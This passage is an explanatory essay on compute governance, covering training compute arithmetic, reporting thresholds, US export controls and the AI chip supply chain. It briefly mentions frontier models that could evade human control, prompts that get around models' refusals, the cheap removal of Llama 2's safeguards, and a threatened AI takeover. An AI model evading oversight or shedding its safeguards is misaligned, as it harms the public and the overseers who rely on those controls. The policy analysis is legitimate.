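# Compute governance: chip supply chains, export controls, cloud checks and training-compute thresholds

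## What compute governance is

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it depends on. "Compute" means both the computing power that trains or runs AI and the hardware that supplies it. A government practises compute governance when it makes companies report how much compute they use, decides who may buy it, or checks what buyers do with it. This approach is practical because the most capable AI models are developed in data centres full of scarce, expensive chips, and officials can find a data centre or stop a shipment of chips much more easily than they can stop an idea from spreading.

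### How a model uses compute

Almost every current AI system is a neural network, a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as the next word of an answer). Training sets those numbers. The developer's software runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of each next word with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with more text. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, as having 405 billion parameters and being trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training requires.

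Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips compute an answer one token at a time. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular product gives an enormous number of answers, so Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most of the world's AI compute already went to inference. But Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, a leading developer, split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. It also estimates that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs of released models. A rule that counts only the final run therefore covers a fairly small part of the compute a developer uses in a year.

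Both jobs need AI chips, the high-end data-centre processors that companies such as NVIDIA build for them. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers designed to draw images. A GPU splits a task across many small cores that work at the same time, and this design suits neural networks very well.

They also need a lot of these chips. NVIDIA's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes, so just storing one copy of the model takes more than ten H100s. Training requires far more chips. The survey's table lists 30.84 million chip-hours on about 16,000 H100s. That would take a single chip about 3,500 years, but 16,000 could do it in about 80 days if they worked as one machine and constantly exchanged results. A group of chips networked in this way is called a cluster. Developers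 usually put a cluster in one data centre because slow connections waste the chips' time.

Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch converts other chips by their peak speed, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, drawing 1.9 gigawatts of power, and the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half of the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from compute providers (also called cloud providers) such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which gives regulators a second set of companies to turn to.

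### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures the total work in a computation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. People often write "FLOPs" for the first and "FLOPS" for the second, which are easy to confuse. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* recommends "FLOP" and "FLOP/s" instead, as used here.

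Take GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Its training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, or 9.89 × 10^14. Dividing the work by the speed gives the time:

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years.

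A thousand H100s would finish in under four days, using the same amount of training compute. No real job keeps a chip at its maximum speed, though. The share of that maximum a job achieves is called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would take 25 years instead of ten, and a thousand would take about nine days instead of four.

(NVIDIA's own specification lists 1,979 trillion for the same chip. The difference, which *peak FLOPS* works through core by core, is that the company doubles the figure for networks in which two out of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. Anyone who copies a speed off a product page can easily be wrong by a factor of two.)

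Rules measure compute both as a total amount of work and as a speed. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at the second threshold would need about 100,000 H100s and, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

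### What governments can do with it

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governance into the three capacities of visibility, allocation and enforcement. They favor governing compute over data or algorithms because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and come from very few suppliers.

Visibility means knowing who is building and using advanced AI. The 2023 executive order is the plainest example. Until then, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, the US government typically heard of a new model when the public did. The order made companies give notice of training runs above the threshold, hand over the results of their safety tests, and report where their large clusters were and how powerful. When the paper came out, no publicly known model had crossed the 10^26 line, so the order was an attempt to be ready early. It also had an awkward side effect, which the paper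 points out: a government file on every frontier training run is just what a foreign spy or a competitor would want to read. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.)

Allocation means influencing who gets compute. A government can deny access, as the United States did in October 2022 when it barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. It can also provide access, as the US National AI Research Resource does by giving computing time to academics who could never outbid a technology company for it. Sastry and colleagues also discuss much bolder versions, including a public reserve that would buy most new AI chips and release them faster or slower to control how quickly the whole field advances. They acknowledge that allocation in general has a weakness, because a government has to know in advance which users will do good and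 which will do harm, and most users do some of each.

Enforcement means acting against those who break a rule, and the penalty can be restricted access to compute. Under a US rule of November 2026, a data centre that was already providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a serious threat because a data centre's chips age within a few years, and it could lose access to newer ones.

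The enforcement ideas that get the most attention are technical and much further off. Engineers might design chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed number of others, so that nobody could assemble a giant cluster from them, or chips that slow down when their digital licence expires. Cryptography might prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had agreed to it. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas "highly speculative", and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of their paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, says that chips with such a networking limit did not exist in 2024.

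### From 2018 to 2026

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) was among the first papers to treat hardware as a way to govern AI. At the time, most writing on AI policy mentioned computing power only as something that had made recent breakthroughs possible. Hwang argued that chip production was more centralised than software or data and easier to monitor, and named export controls and trade policy as the obvious tools. He also warned that researchers might find ways to train models with less compute, and that anxiety about access to chips might push them to look.

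The first large compute governance measure came from security policy. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment and software for making them. The aim was to hold back China, above all its military. BIS revised the rules a year later.

In 2023 the idea entered the AI safety debate. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues proposed regulating frontier models, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licensing. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which a developer would need a licence to use very large amounts of compute, so that the government could step in before a dangerous model existed. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required only reports.

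The paper by Sastry and colleagues followed in February 2024 and gave the field most of its vocabulary. A month later, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) made the case for compute governance to a general audience in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. By then the European Union had chosen its own training-compute threshold for the AI Act, 10^25 operations, and Heim and his co-authors estimated that three or four existing models exceeded it.

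Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

States took up reporting requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked order, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Export controls stayed federal and expanded. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, but it also covers Chinese companies that rent chips in third countries when they could not lawfully import them, a practice earlier controls had left largely unrestricted. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as bringing remote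 access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Its announcement adds that the text was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an export rule. Morrison Foerster reads the record since 2022 as a steady expansion of chip controls "in fits and starts", which seems right for exports but plainly wrong for federal oversight of American developers.

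The newest proposals address that second gap. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety work and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. He argues that a company can get around nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so enforcing even a rule that never mentions compute would require an account of all the company's compute.

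Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose also capping the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

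### Who writes about it, and who disagrees

The literature on compute governance is small and comes from a fairly small group. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit that began in Oxford, produced much of the early work. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American policy institutes, focus on chips, export controls and national security. The Institute for Law and AI works on the legal questions, and Epoch AI supplies most of the numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wants an international agreement much stricter than any now in force. Lifland, Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project.

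People move among these groups and the companies. The 2024 paper had nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call it "healthy" to suspect a bias towards AI developers. The nineteen differed widely over which of the paper's measures, if any, would be desirable.

In 2023, Adam Thierer, a technology policy writer who favours light regulation, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, objected that licensing would shut out competitors and concentrate power, and that the largest firms might capture the regulator. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford questioned training compute as a measure, because an improvement that takes little compute can change what a model can do after it has been trained. Chipmakers complained of lost business in China. Perhaps the most basic objection came from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argued that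 arms control worked for nuclear weapons because inspectors could count them, whereas the important advances in AI happen in people's minds. Supporters of compute governance are in effect betting that regulators can count chips instead.

### The order of the work

The first question in designing a compute governance regime is whether compute is the right thing to control, because for some dangers it isn't. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, needed fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A limit low enough to catch a harmful model trained with so little compute would also catch many harmless ones. If compute does fit the danger, the regulator has to find the steps in the supply chain where a few firms can hold up everyone else. It also has to learn how to count the operations in a training run, since a threshold can't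 be enforced if nobody can tell who has crossed it. The regulator then has to set the threshold and keep revising it, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute every year.

A government that controls chip exports must decide which chips to license and for which buyers, and will soon have to look for chips that smugglers have diverted. Customers who may not buy the chips may still rent access to them, so enforcement also depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are. Because paperwork has limited effect against a determined cheat, there is interest in building checks into the chips. An agreement between rival countries would probably need most of these measures to work already, and each side would have to be able to check them without trusting the other.

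## Deciding whether compute is the right thing to control

The case for controlling compute has two steps. First, a government needs a reason to intervene while a company is still developing a model, instead of waiting to see how people use it. Second, compute has to be the best way to intervene. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second.

### Why regulate development

Most safety law deals with products and their uses. A regulator bans the sale of an unsafe product, or a court makes its manufacturer pay for the harm, and many AI rules likewise apply to particular settings such as law enforcement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that this approach would miss some of the worst risks from frontier models, which it defined as foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could severely threaten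 public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" matters because nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will have such a capability.

Anderljung and colleagues call the difficulty of knowing what a model can do the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add compute, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps are mostly a product of the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers will show a sudden jump where partial credit would show gradual improvement. Anderljung and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often what matters. Their argument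 also doesn't depend on sudden jumps, because users keep finding abilities after release by telling a model to reason step by step, giving it a search engine, or fine-tuning it (training it a little further on special data). A test before release therefore gives only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users have found prompts that get around models' trained refusals. The harm also often depends on facts the developer never sees, since a model that can write copy for a company newsletter can also write it for a propaganda campaign.

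Another problem is that models can spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers that February, users posted them on public websites within a week. A thief can also steal a model before its developer releases it, which a rule about releases would not prevent.

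Sastry and colleagues added that some harms don't depend on how widely a model is used. A single copy could design a pathogen whose description then spreads everywhere, and a model used only inside a company may have access to the company's private code and to its own weights.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. First, companies, researchers and civil society would develop safety standards, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outside experts examine the model. Second, developers would register with regulators and report to them, giving regulators information they would otherwise lack. Third, regulation would need a way to make developers comply. Industry could start by certifying itself, but they expected that a supervisory authority would need power to impose fines, and that developers might eventually need a licence to release a frontier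 model or even to train one. The United States already requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and makes most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

A regulator that acts early knows as little as the developer does. The paper concedes that premature rules could lock in poor standards and slow the research that would make models more reliable. It therefore proposes keeping the burden light and limiting it to the few developers most likely to produce something dangerous. This is reasonable, but it works only if the regulator can identify those developers in advance.

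### Why compute

Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use, because compute costs too much to leave unplanned. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn this only after training or even after release, which is too late if the model can do serious harm or if someone steals it. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, and noted that a developer who can spend that much can also afford to comply.

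Compute is a sensible basis for a rule only if it matters to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew less than 100-fold over the same period. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from larger and more expensive clusters. Developers paid for them because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size increase. According to the blog post *All Watched Over* (2026), AI systems are still getting "bigger and in ever larger data centers".

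Scaling laws predict a model's average error, not whether it can help to design a weapon. If dangerous skills are as unpredictable as Anderljung and colleagues think, compute is a rough guide to danger. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that spending more compute on each answer can make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as models above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats compute as one tool among many, supplemented by capability tests. A rough guide is good enough for a threshold that requires developers to test a model and report the results, but it is much harder to defend for one that requires them to stop.

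Sastry and colleagues then compare compute with the other things a government might try to control. They rate each on four properties.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
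| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Detectability means that outsiders can find the thing being controlled. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world had capacities above 100 megawatts that year, and most are visible in satellite images.

Compute is excludable, which means that somebody can keep others from using it. While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Access to ideas is harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

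Chips are also easy to quantify, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Researchers are at least as important as chips, but nobody has a good way to measure them, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may track or direct them. The remaining property, supply-chain concentration, helps with all the others. A few companies dominate the critical steps in making AI chips, so a government can start counting at the factory.

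Although the ratings are judgements, not measurements, the bottom row seems about right and explains much of the strategy. Very few companies can make a frontier model. Once made, the model is a file, which is hard to find, so it is easier to watch the companies and their chips. The comparison shows that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern, but not whether governing it is enough.

### Dangerous models that need little compute

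Some dangerous models are narrow and take little compute to train. In one experiment that Anderljung and colleagues describe, researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. No plausible compute threshold would have covered that system.

Biology has many such tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 across 76 countries. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 "Red", its category of high concern, and 15 "Amber". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 61.5 per cent of the high-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey of 375 tools, in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

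The 2023 US executive order tried to address this with a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, found only three known models that appeared to exceed it, and doubted that compute was the right measure. Biological tools differ so much that a small one may easily be more dangerous than a large one. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised biology models, so a single threshold would catch the protein models first, whether or not they were riskier.

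Developers of these tools can take other precautions. The makers of Evo 2, a large open model of DNA and RNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. This precaution is only partial, because users can generally remove safeguards from an open model easily and cheaply, as Halstead notes. Halstead would start with regular government reviews of the published literature and a requirement that companies making DNA to order screen their customers' orders. Such screening applies when a design is turned into physical DNA, however little compute went into the design.

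Supporters of compute governance mostly concede that it is a poor fit for narrow models that need little compute. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI. They argue that someone who builds a model to make pathogens more virulent can foresee the harm, and that more targeted laws can deal with it. Sastry and colleagues say that low-compute models will need other policies. Compute is therefore probably the wrong thing to control for narrow biological tools.

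Small general-purpose models are a harder case. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected the scores of more than 5,000 open language models and found that the size a model needed to average 35 per cent on a set of standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the compute needed to repeat real cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and targeted phishing with AI. Ten V100s, an older NVIDIA chip that US export controls don't cover, would be enough for any of these campaigns, and all ten could be bought on eBay for a few thousand dollars. The estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to run the campaigns, which Puri grants is not fully proven.

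Lowering the threshold enough to stop the fraudsters would also block ordinary work. Puri also measured some of that work, including spam detection, transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, and all of it took more compute than the attacks.

This is a good argument against using compute to fight fraud, but it doesn't weaken the original case much. The police can pursue a fraudster afterwards and a court can order compensation, whereas compute governance is meant for harms too large for anyone to compensate. The trend towards smaller models is more worrying, because a small model may be able to do in a few years what only a frontier model can do today. Sastry and colleagues accept this. They think compute governance mostly affects when a dangerous capability becomes widely available and who gets it first, and that society should use the time in between to build defences with the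 help of the most capable models. The amount of time available depends on how fast algorithms improve.

### Copied and stolen weights

A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to the MIRI paper *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deletes every copy of a model's weights may be unable to convince other countries that it has done so.

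Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with the equipment for enriching uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and possible to monitor. They acknowledge that the analogy fails for model weights. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs the uranium to build it, but someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training and copy the weights for free. Safety training doesn't do much to prevent misuse of stolen weights. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, and it then answered most harmful requests.

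One reply is that all this is a reason to act sooner. A licence to train could require protection against theft before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest minimal conditions on releasing the weights of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute, since someone else could download such a model and continue training it past the threshold.

Compute also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Serving a popular chatbot takes thousands of AI chips, so a gang with ten chips can't run a model at that scale. This matters for harms that grow with volume, such as mass disinformation, but much less for designing a pathogen, which might take only a handful of runs. Barnett worries particularly about models that can do AI research, because they could make later models cheaper to train without any large training run of their own.

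Researchers disagree about how early controls need to apply. Anderljung and colleagues propose that a developer train the model, test it, and keep it secure or consider deleting it if it proves too dangerous. Barnett thinks that is too late, because the dangerous model already exists and nobody can verify its deletion. He builds his analysis around a ban on training above a compute threshold. Which of them is right depends on how well companies can protect a model file that hostile governments badly want, and on whether a model could be so dangerous that even a small chance of theft is unacceptable.

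### Telling AI work from other work

A satellite image can show a data centre but not what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues point out that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and that some AI sites might be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Finding out what the chips are doing would mean asking the owner to monitor customers and report on them.

A regulator needs to inspect only a small part of computing. High-end AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Compute providers already know which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how they are networked, which is often enough to recognise a job the size of a frontier training run. Barnett says most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres.

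He also makes an important point about the rest: a small share can still be a lot of chips. If governments lost track of just 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that would be 200,000. Gathered in one cluster and running at 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 15 days:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 × 10^6 seconds.

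A system that tracks 99 per cent of chips could still miss a frontier training run. Military sites add to the problem, because a government may refuse to let anyone in even when it has nothing to hide. At sites that do accept monitoring, it is difficult to distinguish training from inference without reading the customer's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises existing policies for assuming that technical controls are feasible without demonstrating it. The claim that compute is detectable is strong for large clusters in ordinary commercial use, but much weaker for hidden chips and for identifying what any chip is doing.

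### The costs

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance could do harm. Monitoring could expose private activity and commercial secrets that spies and competitors would want, such as how much compute a flagship model took. Digital businesses have grown partly because nobody needed permission to run a program, and requiring it could slow them down.

The most serious drawback is concentration of power, which is the basis of Howard's objection to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Anderljung and colleagues share this worry and add that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse its power to block models. They suggest precautions such as a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated.

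Those precautions would help against capture but do little about the underlying problem. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that compute is useful for both state and corporate control because it is excludable and concentrated. If a government can easily withhold chips from a reckless developer, it can also easily withhold them from a critic. Howard's objection therefore applies most strongly to licences and chip denial, and much less to a rule that only requires companies to report.

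Using compute controls can also make them less effective. People who can't buy controlled chips smuggle or rent them, or buy weaker ones in bulk. In the longer run, a country cut off from chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues call decoupling. If it succeeds, the supply chain will no longer have the concentration that made the controls possible. People dispute how much the controls are to blame for this, since China was already working towards independence in chips before October 2022.

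### Five guardrails, and the rules of 2025 and 2026

To limit these costs, Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. The rules now in force do well on some and poorly on others.

Compute controls should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and the thresholds largely do. A training run of 10^26 operations is far beyond the budget of a university laboratory, and one at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would cost about a tenth as much. However, California's SB 53 adopted the general threshold of the revoked executive order but not the order's lower threshold for biology, so it leaves out the cheap, narrow models that critics worry about.

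SB 53 requires information about developers and their models, which intrudes very little on the privacy of the people who use the models. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips intrudes more, because a data centre has to know where its customers have their headquarters, but it targets companies rather than individuals.

*Compute controls should restrict activity in advance only where the harm would be too great to put right afterwards.* Reporting laws easily meet this standard, since they don't stop anyone from training a model. Export controls do restrict activity in advance. Sastry and colleagues accept national security as a possible justification for them, but call them blunt because they deny chips to an organisation based on who it is, regardless of what it wants to compute. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, with its worldwide licensing, would have been even blunter.

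Governments should review the controls at least once a year, but their record is poor. Anderljung and colleagues offered the figure of 10^26 as an example in July 2023. It went into the executive order that October and then, unchanged, into California law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 165 will exceed the EU's threshold. The export rules have changed often, but hardly through orderly review. BIS, for example, abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months.

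Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards, preferably written into statute, including limits on what a regulator may demand, public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers and court review. State legislatures at least debated and passed their AI laws in public. BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. That rule has the greatest power of any current measure to cut off a company's compute, but it received the least public scrutiny beforehand.

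## Finding the narrow points in the chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them also controls the later steps. A government can use one if buyers have no good substitute, a newcomer would need years to enter, and the government has legal power over every existing supplier. The number of suppliers is easier to check than any of these conditions, but it is a poor guide to how long a control will last.

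### From design to data centre

The shares below come from Sastry and colleagues and date from 2020 to 2023.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Nvidia: over 90% of data-centre GPUs | United States |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | ASML: 100% | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC: about 90% of advanced contract manufacturing | Taiwan, South Korea |
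| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms supply Nvidia | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and specialist packagers | Moderate | Taiwan, China and others |
| Servers | Many electronics firms | Low | Many countries |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Most data centres outside China that can train large models | United States |

Nvidia's figure overstates its dominance a little, because Google's and Amazon's own AI chips aren't GPUs and so aren't counted. Most chip designers own no factories. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes design as primarily an intellectual task, and several cloud companies have learned to do it. Software is harder to copy. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, released its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools in 2018, and Epoch AI judges that it is still years behind.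 When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it never completed a training run, even with engineers sent by Huawei to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals. To catch up with TSMC, a manufacturer needs both the machines and the skill to run them quickly and with few faults. SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC takes about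 three months on similar processes.

HBM is a stack of memory dies (single pieces of silicon) that sits beside the processor and feeds it data through thousands of tiny wires. It has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of component spending for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while the processor dies stayed near 13 or 14 per cent. A new supplier has to master both advanced memory and the stacking. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is three to four years behind the leaders, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

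Packaging joins the processor and memory into one device. TSMC does this for Nvidia, but Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience assembling chips, so packaging is a poor chokepoint against China. Server assembly is a worse one, since many firms can do it. Large cloud providers are a good place to check what customers do, but controlling them wouldn't stop another country from making its own chips.

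Only some of these companies are based in the United States. The US government can restrict sales by many of the others through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. It also depends on allied governments to adopt similar controls, and where they don't, Chinese buyers can sometimes turn to another supplier.

### Chipmaking equipment

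The October 2022 export controls already covered chipmaking equipment. EUV lithography meets all four conditions better than any other step. CEIAS reports that China has partly built prototypes, but that they are probably far from reliable or fully functional.

SMIC's substitute is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology. DUV machines can print finer patterns than their designers intended if they expose the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. American Affairs describes SMIC as under pressure to push its ASML machines this way for Huawei, often with low and inconsistent yields (the share of dies that work). The best process SMIC uses in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep SMIC at the equivalent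 of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation or worse until at least 2030. (These labels name generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

Low yields hurt large chips most. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 per cent of them work. That gives a D of about 0.0026 and a yield of only 12 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. At the same defect rate, the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, would yield about 18 per cent, and the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950 about 35 per cent. This is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

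Analysts have disagreed about whether that is enough. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged SMIC's newest process good enough for phones but not viable for data-centre chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* argued that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei's 950 combines two of the smaller dies this way, so the process evidently works for AI chips, though this doesn't show at what cost.

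The controls are much weaker on machines for stacking dies. According to Epoch AI, they cover the American company Lam Research's machines for etching the deep holes that connect stacked layers, but not those of its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron. The machines that bond wafers together are uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use these gaps to stack layers of processor circuits and fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography, though its first stacked Ascend chip isn't due until 2030.

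### High-bandwidth memory

The HBM market met the test for a chokepoint, but the United States didn't announce controls on HBM until December 2024, more than two years after the first chip controls. Chinese firms could see the new control coming and used the time to buy roughly 13 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the control will have taken about two years to have its full effect.

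The shortage now shows in Huawei's products. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones and laptops, and is meant for reading a user's prompt, a stage of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which writes the answer. In early December 2026 Huawei presented a successor, the 960DT, and asked prospective customers to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's researchers will also present a conference paper in February on a custom memory design with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. The design may help eventually, but it is still far from mass production.

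### Foundries and their customers

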